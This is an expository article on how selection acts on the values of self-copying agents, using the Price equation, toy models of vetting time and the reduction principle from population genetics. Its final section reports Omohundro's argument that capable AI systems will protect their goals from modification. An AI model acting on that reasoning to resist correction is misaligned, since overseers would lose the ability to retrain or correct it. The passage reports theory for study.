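# Selection pressures for stable and drifting values in evolving agents

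## Values, copying and selection

Agents that copy themselves or design their own successors pass on their values with varying fidelity. A software agent may duplicate its own files, or a firm may open a branch in another country, and the copy or branch can end up pursuing goals its maker never pursued. Research on value stability in evolving agents concerns when competition favours makers whose values survive copying intact, and when it favours makers who tolerate some loss. Much of the theory comes from population genetics, with contributions from economics and the study of culture. According to a 2022 conjecture, which makers competition favours depends on how near the agents are to a qualitatively new frontier, meaning unclaimed resources or ideas of an unfamiliar kind.

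Suppose one kind of agent splits into two copies in a day, with some risk that a copy wants something different from the original. Another kind takes two days, using the extra day for checking, and both copies want exactly what the original wanted. Which kind becomes common?

*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives an example in which two types differ only in how fast they reproduce. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but one type divides daily and the other every second day, so the fast type multiplies by 2 a day and the slow type by the square root of 2, about 1.41. After ten days, a single fast agent has 1,024 descendants and a single slow one has 32. The example can be extended to values by supposing that the slow type copies carefully and always preserves its values, while each of the fast type's hasty copies has a 90% chance of keeping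 its maker's values, and lost values never come back. On average, about 357 of the 1,024 fast descendants then still want what their founder wanted, eleven times as many as the careful agent's 32. The other 667 want other things, which does the founder little harm while there is room for everyone but may do it a great deal once there isn't. The careful agent leaves more like-minded descendants only if hasty copies keep their values less than about 71% of the time.

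An agent's values are what its choices tend to bring about. They are separate from its beliefs and skills, so two agents that both work to fill a granary share a value even if one of them is wrong about where grain grows. Fidelity is the probability that a copy or successor keeps its maker's values. The hasty copier has a fidelity of 0.9. Value stability means high fidelity. Vetting is the time or resources an agent spends checking that a successor shares its values, like the careful copier's extra day. A lineage is an agent together with its copies and successors. Value drift is a change in values between an agent and its later self, copies or successors. Selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies, or gain more influence, than others. The definition includes influence because an agent can come to control a great deal without multiplying.

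### What selection requires

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation), and parents' contribution to later generations correlates with their offspring's (heredity). A population evolves while all three conditions hold.

These conditions do not require genes. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance can be cultural rather than Mendelian, and that selection does not require scarcity. Two bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if they divide at different speeds. The conditions therefore apply to values when agents hold different ones, the differences affect how many copies the agents make or how much they control, and copies tend to share their makers' values.

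Godfrey-Smith notes that, for selection to act, parent and offspring need only resemble each other more than two individuals picked at random from different generations do. Selection can therefore act on values that agents transmit quite badly. Godfrey-Smith also finds Lewontin's 1970 wording, which requires fitness to be heritable, too strict. If tall individuals have more children in this generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects fitness by then. A value could likewise become more common in the next generation even if it no longer gives an advantage.

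Godfrey-Smith adds the condition that differences in the trait must help cause the differences in reproduction. Holders of a value may multiply by luck, for example because they happened to run on machines with spare capacity. Or the value may have come with a skill that caused the extra reproduction. In both cases the value becomes common without selection having favoured it, and anyone who infers what the environment rewards from the population's values will get the wrong answer.

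### Four meanings of drift

If the founder of a lineage of agents gave a tenth of its earnings to famine relief and the present members give nothing, an observer would probably say that the lineage's values have drifted. The change in giving could have happened in at least four ways, which have little in common.

Copying may have garbled the instruction to give, with no bias in any direction. This is random copying error, the simplest case of random drift. (Population geneticists also use "drift" for luck in who reproduces, which alters the make-up of a population without any mistake in copying.) Selection may instead have caused the change, if a few non-givers appeared early, used the saved tenth to make more copies, and outgrew the givers, even though no giver changed. The agents may also have thought hard about what they owed to strangers, changed their minds, and stood by the change.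 This is endorsed revision, which counts as low fidelity under the definition, though the agents would not call it a failure. Finally, the agents' values may have stayed the same while their behaviour changed, because they learned that wells prevent more hunger than shipments of grain do.

Someone who sees only the donations cannot tell these causes apart, and they have different remedies. More careful copying would have prevented the garbling, but it would do little about non-givers who already exist and are multiplying faster. An agent also might not want a safeguard that stopped it from correcting its own moral mistakes.

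### The Price equation

The Price equation, from population genetics, exactly separates change caused by unequal copying from change caused by unfaithful copying. George Price published it in the early 1970s, and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) gives a short derivation.

Sort the ancestors into types. Let q be a type's share of the population, w the average number of copies its members leave, and z whatever one wants to measure, for instance 1 for agents that hold some value V and 0 for agents that don't. Let W and Z be the population averages of w and z. Among the descendants, q′ is the share that comes from a given type, whether or not those descendants still resemble it, and it equals qw/W. The average of z among them is z′. The change in Z is Σq′z′ − Σqz. Subtract and add Σq′z, and it becomes

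ΔZ = Σ(q′ − q)z + Σq′(z′ − z)

or, in the statistical notation that most biologists use,

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(wΔz)/W.

The change in a trait's average equals a selection term plus a transmission term. The selection term measures the extent to which agents with more of the trait leave more copies. The transmission term is the average difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, weighted by the number of copies each agent makes. Frank insists that the transmission term covers everything other than selection, including new food sources and lightning strikes.

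Suppose 50 of 100 agents hold V. Holders leave 1.2 copies each on average and the others leave 1.0, so the next generation has 60 copies of holders and 50 of non-holders. Selection alone would raise V's share from 50% to 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. But if each holder's copy loses V with probability 0.1, about six of the 60 lose it, and V's share falls to 54 out of 110, or 49.1%, even though its holders leave more copies. In the equation, the selection term is 0.05/1.1, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, and the transmission term is −0.06/1.1, a loss of 5.5.

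The Price equation by itself covers only one step, so predicting how far V eventually falls requires assumptions about later steps. The simplest are that the rates stay constant and that no copy regains V. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2012) gives the classic result for this situation, which is that the disadvantaged type settles at a frequency of μ/s, where μ is the rate of copying error and s is the disadvantage. Non-holders leave a sixth fewer copies than holders, so s is 1/6. Since μ is 0.1, non-holders settle at 60% of the population and V at 40%. Each extra percentage point of copying error lowers V's long-run share by six points. V would hold 94% of the population at an error rate of 1%, and above 16.7% it would disappear even if it kept helping the agents that had it.

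So a lack of change is not evidence that selection has stopped. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealth is heritable and the wealthy have more children, but children tend to end up poorer than their parents. With Godfrey-Smith's numbers, adapted from Brandon's, the distribution of wealth stays exactly the same from one generation to the next.

Reading the two terms as the effects of two separate causes requires care, as Okasha and Otsuka show in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. They ask what would have happened without selection and with everything else unchanged. If all 100 agents had made 1.1 copies each with the same copying error, V would have fallen to 45%. It actually fell to 49.1%, so selection made a difference of 4.1 points, whereas the selection term is 4.5. The two figures differ because selection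 produces more copies of the agents whose copies can lose V. The discrepancy is small here, but it grows when the agents that make the most copies also copy least accurately, as the hasty agent does.

The transmission term includes changes from both garbled copying and endorsed revision, and the equation doesn't distinguish between them. If z measures donations instead of values, the term also includes the change in agents that switched from grain to wells.

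### Wanting stability and selection for stability

How much an agent cares about its successors sharing its values is separate from whether its environment favours agents that transmit their values faithfully. An agent that vets every successor for a year may leave fewer successors than its neighbours do, and its lineage may die out even though its values never changed. An agent that doesn't care whether its successors share its values can still belong to a highly stable lineage if altered copies happen to fail.

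Selection can proceed without the agents knowing about it or aiming at anything. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI agents built on the same language model solved arithmetic problems for pay. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before its task. When agents went bankrupt, new ones with altered copies of successful agents' prompts replaced them. Nobody told the agents how the market paid or that bankruptcy was possible, and they had no memory. The population still adapted to whichever payment rule the experimenters had set. In a comparison run, the experimenters removed agents at random to see what the copying process did without selection. The experiment measured accuracy and length of output, which are closer to skill and habit than to values.

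A wish to preserve one's values can affect selection because it changes how an agent copies. In the example with V, suppose some holders start vetting their copies, and the copies inherit the habit. Suppose also that vetting eliminates copying error but takes time, so these agents leave fewer than 1.2 copies. Once V has levelled off at 40%, the average agent leaves 1.08 copies, and holders who vet must leave more than that to spread. They do so if vetting reduces their output by less than a tenth, which is the share that holders who don't vet lose to error.

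The first example, in which some agents copied themselves every day and others every two days, had no such limit. The hasty habit outgrew the careful one at any level of fidelity, provided copies inherited the habit. Values in that example had no effect on how fast an agent multiplied, so copies that lost them were at no disadvantage. Selection favors preserving a value only if it helps its holders copy themselves or gain influence, however much they treasure it.

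### Fidelity as an inherited trait

All this assumes that copies can inherit a way of copying, and in biology they do. The best-studied case is poliovirus, in which one change to the polymerase, the enzyme that copies the genome, makes copying about three times more faithful. According to *Mechanisms of viral mutation*, this variant became more common when researchers grew the virus in ribavirin, a drug that causes copying errors. Population geneticists use the term "modifier" for a heritable trait that alters how faithfully other traits are passed on.

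*Why are RNA virus mutation rates so damn high?* reports that the faithful strain is less fit than the normal virus in cell culture and in mice, and fitter only in the presence of mutagens. It adds that experiments have had trouble showing that the lower error rate is the cause, rather than some other effect of the same change. In *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*, Pfeiffer and Kirkegaard (2005) gave both strains the same harmful mutation, which a further mutation could reverse. The faithful strain could not compete even when it started with a tenfold advantage in numbers.

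The errors may have been useful, since the virus needed a mutation to escape its handicap. *A speed–fidelity trade-off determines the mutation rate and virulence* supports another explanation, that the errors are a harmful side effect of fast copying, which helps the virus more than the errors hurt it. In the paper's experiments, selecting directly for faster replication produced polymerases that made more mistakes. Its model suggests that selection for speed has pushed the virus's error rate to a level that does it real harm.

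The disagreement over viral copying fidelity also applies to agents with values, although fidelity in viruses concerns nucleotides. If agents tolerate value drift only because vetting is slow, then quick vetting that takes few resources would raise fidelity. But low fidelity could persist even when vetting takes no time or resources if the errors themselves help a lineage survive.

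## The conjecture about frontiers

The 2022 essay that proposed the frontier conjecture starts from a difficulty with a plan open to any patient agent. An agent whose values are gentle or take many resources to satisfy can behave exactly like a ruthless competitor while competition lasts, accumulate resources, and spend them on what it cares about afterwards. If every agent could do this without any disadvantage, competition would no longer affect which values prevail, a state known as decoupling. But the agent that eventually spends the resources is a later self, a copy or a redesigned successor, and the plan works only if that agent still wants what the first one wanted. Vetting the later agent to make sure of this takes resources, and some agents need to use much more than others.

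Suppose two lineages design their own successors. One wants forests preserved, so it has to check that each new design wants this too. The other wants its successors to have power and doesn't mind what they do with it. Almost any capable successor will satisfy the second lineage, so it can skip most of the checks and start building sooner. According to the essay, this time saving is a competitive advantage that pushes agents away from perfect value stability. The second lineage still has a consistent goal, but a wide range of futures would satisfy it.

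The essay uses "successor" broadly. Some people give money away while young because they fear they will later stop wanting to, and some religious believers avoid learning things that might disturb their faith. Both groups protect their present values by giving up a chance to gain wealth or knowledge. Countries have faced a similar choice about whether to send out colonists or hire mercenaries, who often broke with them. Some of the colonies became very influential, and the essay credits part of that influence to the parent countries that took the risk. It suggests that the same thing can happen within one mind, since people whose bold moves succeed become bolder, including in ways that may change their values.

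The essay also describes a pressure in the other direction. Agents that make successors similar to themselves will have more descendants like them. Together, the two pressures favour a level of value stability that varies with circumstances and need not be the highest possible.

### Autopoietic agents

To describe what competition rewards, the essay defines autopoietic agents (from the Greek for "self-making") as beings whose actions increase, in expectation, the number and influence of similar beings in the future. The definition ignores motives, so it can include an agent that seeks power for its successors, a machine that wants only paperclips, or an agent that follows fixed moral rules, as long as its actions spread its kind. The essay concludes that the most effectively autopoietic agents will end up controlling the future, and concedes that this is true more or less by definition.

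The comparison depends heavily on what counts as "similar", and the essay sets no standard for this. The hasty agent, which copied itself daily, had 1,024 descendants after ten days, while the careful agent had 32. If every descendant counts as similar, the hasty agent is far ahead. But if only descendants that share the original agent's values count, and hasty copies keep their maker's values only 60% of the time, the hasty agent has about six and the careful agent has 32.

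So the pressure towards stability partly depends on how one measures success, except where altered copies do worse than faithful ones. The colonies raise the same problem, because a parent country that lost them gained overall only if their later influence counts as its own.

### Near and far from a frontier

The essay's appendix, which its author labels speculation, proposes that selection favours less stability the nearer agents are to a complex or new frontier (the essay's term is "boundary"). A frontier can be physical, such as untouched solar systems reached by a spacefaring civilisation, or conceptual, such as a fertile new class of processor designs or neural network architectures. It is qualitatively new if its resources or ideas are arranged differently from those at any frontier the agents have met before. A hundredth solar system much like the other ninety-nine would be a frontier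 but not a qualitatively new one.

Where resources are fixed, a population can't keep growing, so agents on average only replace themselves, but near a frontier they can on average multiply. According to the essay, agents there therefore have more to gain from reckless expansion, and selection favours those that quickly grab a lot of the new resources. Novelty adds to the pressure because it is hard to verify how successors will behave in conditions that nobody has met. A completely new class of mind might offer large gains in ability but make it harder to prove anything about what it wants. Successors may also find it harder to coordinate with one another in unfamiliar territory.

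Nearness to a frontier is a matter of degree and depends on the kind of agent. Territory that one kind has used lightly may look ideal for expansion to a more sophisticated kind. The physical and conceptual landscapes also contain smaller frontiers within larger ones. The essay therefore calls it plausible that there will be enough frontiers to keep the favoured level of stability below the maximum for a very long time. This flexibility makes the conjecture hard to test, because a defender could always explain a low-fidelity population in an apparently settled environment by pointing to an overlooked frontier. A fair test needs a measure of nearness that doesn't refer to fidelity, such as the average number of copies agents leave, or how well checks developed on old designs predict the behaviour of new ones.

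The reasoning also conflates three claims that could be true or false independently: that selection is stronger at a frontier, that more is lost by taking time to vet when growth is fast, and that novelty makes vetting less effective.

### Abundance and the strength of selection

Plentiful resources do not by themselves make selection stronger. The selection term in the Price equation depends on relative reproductive success, the number of copies an agent leaves divided by the population's average. If every agent leaves twice as many copies, relative success stays the same and so does the selection term. The strength of selection depends on how widely relative success varies. In one generation, selection can shift a trait's average, measured in standard deviations of the trait, by at most the standard deviation of relative success.

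Suppose half the agents in a crowded population leave two copies each and the other half leave none. The average is one, relative success is 2 or 0, and its variance is 1. At a frontier, half the agents leave four copies each and half leave two. The gap is still two copies, but the average is now three, relative success is 1.33 or 0.67, and its variance is 0.11. If the agents that hold some value V are the more successful half of each population, V goes from 50% to 100% of the crowded population in one generation, but from 50% to 67% at the frontier. Selection is weaker in the frontier population, which triples every generation.

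A frontier can also have the opposite effect. If one agent in ten finds a way in and leaves 20 copies while the rest leave one each, the variance of relative success is about 3.9. This variance is only an upper limit on selection. The successful tenth may have been the agents closest to the frontier, as often happens when a species spreads into empty land, and then their success has nothing to do with their values. Abundance could also speed up selection by shortening generations, since the same relative differences would then act more times a year.

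*Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* instead attributes human values to Malthusian competition, which occurs when a population has grown to the limit of its resources. The keynote is an argument rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which selection transforms the crowded population fastest. The conjecture does not need the claim that selection is stronger at a frontier, provided that one of its other two claims holds.

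### A toy model of vetting time

The essay contains no equations. The toy model below is this reference's own. Its numbers are chosen for convenience and do not describe real agents.

An agent takes one unit of time to make its copies and a further v units to vet them, so a generation lasts 1 + v. It leaves R copies. Without vetting, half of the copies keep its values, and each unit of vetting divides the remaining failures by e, about 2.72. Fidelity is therefore

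F(v) = 1 − 0.5e^(−v).

Lost values never come back. The copies that keep the founder's values multiply by R·F(v) each generation, which gives them a growth rate per unit of time of

r = ln(R·F(v))/(1 + v).

Setting the derivative of r with respect to v to zero gives the best vetting time, which satisfies

F′(v)/F(v) = r.

The left side is the proportional gain in faithful copies from a little more vetting, and the right side is the proportional growth the lineage gives up by waiting. An agent should stop vetting once another hour of it would add fewer faithful copies than an hour of growth would.

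| Copies per agent (R) | Best vetting time (v) | Fidelity | Growth rate of faithful copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.35 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

An agent that barely replaces itself does best to spend more than three times as long vetting its copies as making them, while one that leaves four copies should hardly vet at all. The best vetting time grows without limit as R, the number of copies an agent leaves, falls towards 1, and it is zero once R exceeds 2e, or about 5.4. So the claim that fast growth makes vetting less worthwhile holds in the model without assuming that selection is stronger at a frontier.

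How much fidelity falls depends on how efficient the vetting is. If vetting achieved ten times as much per unit of time, the best fidelity at R = 4 would be 0.90 instead of 0.58, for about the same vetting time. Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether very capable agents could vet that efficiently.

In the model, delay can be a disadvantage even when the population isn't growing. Suppose that agents risk destruction at a constant rate m while they work, so that the chance of surviving a generation is e^(−m(1+v)). The growth rate becomes ln(R·F(v))/(1 + v) − m. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which v is best. With R = 4 and m = 0.72, faithful copies die as fast as they multiply. If altered copies all fail, the population stays the same size and there is no frontier, but the best fidelity is still 0.58. Delay is a disadvantage here because an agent that waits may die before it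 copies.

The essay infers that a fixed supply of resources leads to high stability, but this depends on how crowding limits the population. Crowding favours patient vetting if it reduces the number of copies an agent can make. If it instead destroys agents at any moment, and the survivors make many copies, haste can be as advantageous as it is without crowding.

### When vetting takes resources

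Everything so far assumes that vetting delays copying. Agents might instead vet in parallel, with some of their machines testing new copies while others carry on working. If vetting takes a share v of an agent's resources but no extra time, faithful copies multiply by R(1 − v)F(v) each generation. The best v then satisfies F′(v)/F(v) = 1/(1 − v), which doesn't depend on R. With the fidelity curve above, the best share is zero. If vetting is ten times as effective, so that F(v) = 1 − 0.5e^(−10v), the best share is about 15.5% and fidelity is 0.89, whether agents leave 1.1 copies or four. Abundance doesn't change the best share because vetting reduces a richer agent's copying by the same proportion as a poorer one's.

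Software suggests another arrangement, in which an agent checks a design once and then copies the file as often as it likes. Suppose that it has the resources for R copies, spends the price of v copies on checking the design, and uses the rest to copy it. Faithful copies then multiply by (R − v)F(v), with F(v) = 1 − 0.5e^(−v) as before. At R = 2 the best outlay is the price of 0.30 copies, which gives a fidelity of 0.63. At R = 4 it is the price of 0.75 copies, and fidelity is 0.76. Here abundance favours more stability, the reverse of the conjecture, because the agent spreads the fixed cost of checking over more copies. (The calculation deals in averages. If the check misses a flaw, every copy has it.)

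So the conjecture depends on how vetting uses time and resources. Abundance lowers the fidelity that selection favours when vetting delays copying, leaves it unchanged when vetting takes a constant share of resources, and raises it when one check serves for many copies. The first case applies to a firm that can't open a branch until it has trained a manager it trusts. It doesn't apply to an AI system that can test a successor on spare hardware without delaying anything, unless rivals are claiming territory while the tests run.

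### What novelty does to vetting

The essay's other reason for expecting low fidelity at a frontier is that unfamiliar conditions make successors hard to check. In the model where vetting takes time, suppose vetting becomes half as effective, so that F(v) = 1 − 0.5e^(−v/2). At R = 2, the agent's best vetting time rises from 0.93 to about 1.36, but fidelity still falls from 0.80 to 0.75.

The effect differs at other levels of abundance. At R = 1.1, vetting time nearly doubles, from 3.35 to about 6.5, and fidelity stays at 0.98. Delay is only a small disadvantage there, so the agent can make up for bad tests by running them longer. At R = 4, the agent gives up vetting altogether and fidelity drops from 0.58 to 0.50. Novelty alone mostly makes agents slower, and it lowers fidelity noticeably only when growth already puts slow agents at a large disadvantage. This supports the essay's emphasis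 on frontiers that are both rich and unfamiliar. The model also suggests that observers shouldn't infer fidelity from effort, since at R = 2 the agents that vet longer are the ones whose values drift more.

But unfamiliar conditions may also make an unvetted copy more likely to go wrong, which has the opposite effect on fidelity from weakening the checks. Suppose that vetting works as well as it did originally but only 20% of unvetted copies keep their maker's values instead of 50%, so that F(v) = 1 − 0.8e^(−v). At R = 2 the best vetting time rises to about 1.57 and fidelity rises from 0.80 to 0.83, because unvetted copies now fail so often that extra vetting is worth the time. If the same conditions also make vetting half as effective, the best fidelity returns to 0.80, but the agent spends three times as long on vetting as it did originally.

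The designers of a completely new class of mind would probably have both less experience of how such minds turn out and fewer reliable ways of examining them. The conjecture holds only if the loss of reliable tests outweighs the greater need for testing, and the essay gives no reason to expect this. So the claim about novelty is less well supported than the claim about time.

### Lineages that accept altered copies

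The model counts only the copies that keep the founder's values. That leaves out the agents at the centre of the essay's argument, which count altered copies as successes. A lineage that is content with any successor has no reason to vet, so it grows at ln R. At R = 1.1, 2 and 4, its growth rate is 0.10, 0.69 and 1.39, compared with 0.018, 0.25 and 0.72 for the faithful copies of the best careful lineage. The easygoing lineage grows faster in every case, and its lead widens from 0.08 to 0.67 as copies become more plentiful. This is the model's strongest support for the conjecture.

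However, being content with any successor is itself a value, and hasty copying can lose it like any other. A successor may be fussy about its own successors and slow down to vet them. If half of all hasty copies lose the easygoing attitude, the number of easygoing agents doesn't grow at R = 2, because each leaves two copies and on average only one is easygoing. The careful lineage would overtake them. For easygoing agents to multiply faster than the best careful ones, their attitude must survive hasty copying at least 93% of the time at R = 1.1, 64% at R = 2 and 51% at R = 4.

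The essay's argument therefore depends on indifference being more stable than other values. One reason to think it is more stable is that a successor could switch from building bridges to composing music and still not mind what its own successors want, whereas a lineage devoted to forests has failed as soon as its members prefer bridges. But indifference could also be fragile, since any successor that comes to care strongly about something has a reason to start checking its own successors' values. When resources are abundant, the easygoing lineage doesn't have to pass on its indifference as reliably, and at R = 4 it can tolerate losing it in almost half of its copies.

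The model also assumes that altered copies do no harm to faithful ones. Suppose two founders live at a frontier where R = 4. The hasty founder vets for 0.18 units, which suits the frontier, and the cautious founder vets for 3.35 units, which would suit a place where R = 1.1. After ten generations, the hasty founder has on average 1,048,576 descendants, of whom about 4,700 still share its values. The cautious founder has about 43 descendants, of whom about 41 share its values. By the model's measure, the hasty founder has done more than a hundred times better.

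It has while there is room for everyone. Once the frontier fills up, its 4,700 like-minded descendants will have to compete with more than a million relatives who want other things and are just as good at copying themselves. The model holds R constant and leaves out competition, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 4,700 would last. A founder that knew when the frontier would close might do best to copy hastily at first and vet more carefully as that time approached. This would work only if its descendants still cared about the founder's values when the time came to switch.

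## Why constant conditions favour faithful copying

The vetting model counted only the copies that kept their founder's values, so it assumed that fidelity mattered. Population genetics gives a similar result without assuming that anyone cares what descendants want. If conditions stay constant and accurate copying has no drawbacks, accurate copiers come to outnumber careless ones, because careless copying keeps giving successful agents less successful descendants.

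### The simplest case

Suppose a population contains two types of agent. The favoured type holds a value that helps it multiply. The altered type has lost the value and leaves a fraction s fewer copies. Each copy of a favoured agent loses the value with probability u, and no copy regains it. Measure reproduction so that a favoured agent leaves one copy, and let p be the favoured type's share and W the population's average. In the next generation, the favoured type's share is

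p′ = p(1 − u)/W.

The share stops changing when W = 1 − u. Since W also equals 1 − s(1 − p), the altered type then makes up u/s of the population. This is the same balance between copying error and selection that left V at 40%. As long as s is larger than u, the average agent falls short of the best by exactly u, however harmful each error is, because milder errors persist for more generations.

Suppose a modifier cuts u from 0.02 to 0.01, and copies inherit it. More of an agent's copies then keep the helpful value, though the agent leaves no more copies in total. Favoured agents with the modifier multiply by 0.99 each generation and those without it by 0.98. The ratio of the first group to the second therefore grows by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1%, per generation, and about 160-fold over 500 generations. If one favoured agent in a thousand has the modifier at the start, about 14% have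 it after 500 generations and 96% after 1,000.

However, if the modifier first appears in an agent that has already lost the helpful value, it preserves the loss and dies out with that agent's descendants. When s is 0.1, a fifth of the agents in the original population have lost the value.

### The reduction principle

The example is a special case of what population geneticists call the reduction principle. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman (2017), in *Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination*, prove that selection favours lower rates of error when a population is near a balance between constant selection and the processes that produce variation. Their proof covers mutation, migration, and recombination (the reshuffling of parents' genes in sexual reproduction). According to the review *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to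 demography and genetics*, rivals can displace any rate under these conditions except the lowest possible one, which is typically zero.

The mathematics rests on a theorem that Samuel Karlin published in 1982. It shows that when things grow at different rates depending on their state, and some process moves them between states, more movement means slower growth overall. For example, suppose one type of agent multiplies by 1.2 per generation and another by 1.0, and errors turn each type into the other equally often. With no errors, the population eventually multiplies by 1.2 per generation. With 10% errors it multiplies by 1.13, with 20% by 1.11 and with 50% by 1.10, the plain average of the two types. Some errors turn a slower agent into a faster one, but errors still slow growth because the faster type is more common, so more agents change from faster to slower than the reverse.

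Altenberg (2008) proves a version of this result under strict conditions in *The Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Linear Variation in Genetic Transmission*. The population is infinite, and a type's reproductive success doesn't depend on how common it is. The modifier scales every kind of copying error by the same factor, has no direct effect on reproduction, and passes to offspring without error. The types must also differ in reproductive success, since otherwise copying errors don't affect growth.

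The theorem doesn't require a population of constant size, which matters for the frontier conjecture. *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection* (2013) applies the principle to a speculative theory in which universes produce new universes with slightly different physical laws. In its model, the number of universes grows without limit, and those with the most faithful inheritance come to dominate. Unlimited room therefore doesn't favour careless copying by itself. A frontier favours less faithful copying only if it also makes careful copying use up time or resources, or changes which values help.

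The principle also doesn't protect everything an agent values. *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci* notes that it doesn't apply to genes that make no difference to fitness, and that fine-tuned copying would leave those genes with higher error rates. The same would be true of a fondness for poetry that neither helps nor hinders copying. It might still last if one procedure copies everything, as when a computer duplicates a whole file, because selection for accurate copying of the useful parts would then preserve the fondness too.

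Some values are matters of degree, such as how much weight an agent gives to caution. *Wanted* (Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues, 2026) extends modifier theory to random variation in any kind of inheritance, genetic or not. In its model, fitness falls with the square of a trait's distance from the best value. If copying adds random variation with variance σ², the average loss of fitness is also σ², whether the parent is at the best value or far from it. A few offspring may still, by chance, do better than any careful copy.

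Experiments broadly support the principle. Weinreich and colleagues report that variants with low mutation rates often take over asexual laboratory populations that are already well adapted. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, researchers deleted a DNA repair system from asexual populations, and some of these quickly evolved lower mutation rates. These populations couldn't restore the missing system, so there must be more than one way to copy accurately.

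### Why copying stays imperfect

In 1937, the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why mutation persists if selection favours lower error rates, but he could not answer the question. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* lists the pressures on the mutation rate that biologists now recognise. Harmful mutations push the rate down, while helpful mutations and the energy and time needed for proofreading and repair push it up.

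In the example with two types, cutting u from 0.02 to 0.01 saves at most about 1% of an agent's output, while cutting it from 0.0002 to 0.0001 saves only 0.01%. Each halving of the error rate saves half as much as the one before, so even a check that uses few resources eventually stops being worthwhile.

Chance limits how faithful copying can become, even when checking copies uses no resources. In a finite population, some agents leave more copies by luck, which outweighs small advantages. Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis holds that selection lowers error rates until further improvements would be too small to overcome chance. As a rough rule, selection in a clonal population of N agents has little effect on fitness differences smaller than 1/N. A modifier that halves u gains about u/2, so u should stop falling at around 2/N, which is 0.2% for a thousand agents and 0.0002% for a million.

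Mutation rates broadly fit this pattern. Weinreich and colleagues cite a comparison across cellular life in which population size accounts for about 80% of the variation in mutation rates. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* puts the difference between single-celled eukaryotes, whose populations are huge, and vertebrates at two to three orders of magnitude. It also casts doubt on whether the hypothesis explains the differences among mammals, whose population sizes vary much less.

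The advantage of faithful copying also depends on whether a modifier continues to be inherited with the traits it protects. Sexual reproduction soon separates a gene that causes mutations from most of the mutations it has caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* gives Lynch's estimate that selection against such a gene is therefore about as strong as the harm from one generation's new mutations. If s is 0.1, the 1% advantage in the example shrinks to about 0.1%. Agents that duplicate themselves whole are more like asexual organisms and keep the full advantage. Agents that borrow one another's copying tools would lose part of it, because the agent that benefits from an accurate tool may not be the one whose descendants keep using it.

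### When errors are too frequent

Selection can preserve a helpful value only if copying is accurate enough. When holders of V left 1.2 copies each and other agents left 1.0, V disappeared once more than 16.7% of copies lost it. The chemist Manfred Eigen analysed this limit, known as the error threshold, for self-replicating molecules in the 1970s.

The limit is tighter for complicated values. Suppose a value has L parts, copying garbles each part with probability e, and garbling any part destroys the value. If holders multiply a times as fast as other agents, the value lasts only while a(1 − e)^L is greater than 1, which means L must be less than about ln(a)/e. If a is 1.2, the value can have at most 18 parts at an error rate of 1% per part, or 182 at 0.1%. A simple desire for more machines could therefore survive an error rate that would destroy a detailed idea of fairness, even if both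 help their holders equally.

High error rates can also change which agents succeed. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) evolved two populations of small self-copying computer programs from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The researchers then had the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower type won once the rate was high enough, because mutations harmed it less. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, picturing the robust types on low, broad hills and the fast ones on high, narrow peaks. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* objects to treating it as an alternative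 to survival of the fittest, since robustness is part of fitness at high error rates.

Suppose a brittle agent makes three copies and any error ruins a copy, while a robust agent makes two copies and only a fifth of errors ruin one. If a copy contains an error with probability U, the brittle type multiplies by 3(1 − U) and the robust type by 2(1 − 0.2U). The brittle type grows faster until U reaches about 38%. This crossover is separate from the error threshold, and *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* also distinguishes the two.

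Robustness does not guarantee stable values, because a robust agent's copies keep multiplying after an error even though they may want something different from what their maker did. Easygoing agents are an extreme case, because they count any successor as a success. Robustness also weakens selection for accurate copying. Reducing U from 0.4 to 0.2 lets the brittle type multiply 33% faster but the robust type only 4% faster. A population that adapts to frequent errors by becoming robust may therefore never evolve better copying, and its values can keep drifting.

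Artificial replicators show similar effects. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, fatal mutations became rarer as the networks evolved under a high mutation rate, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. Some designs can replicate quickly and still tolerate mutations. The simulations in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy* kept populations on a high, narrow fitness peak by reducing interactions between genes and the number of traits each gene affected. An agent that stored its values separately might benefit in the same way, because an error in one value would leave the others intact.

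### Agents that protect their goals

A separate argument concerns agents that think about their descendants, which the argument above does not require. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all sufficiently capable goal-directed systems will protect their goals from modification. An agent that judges a proposed change to its goals by its present goals will expect the changed version to achieve less of what it now wants. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of an agent that loves books and, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion, comes to want to burn them. The agent would have strong reason to prevent this in advance.

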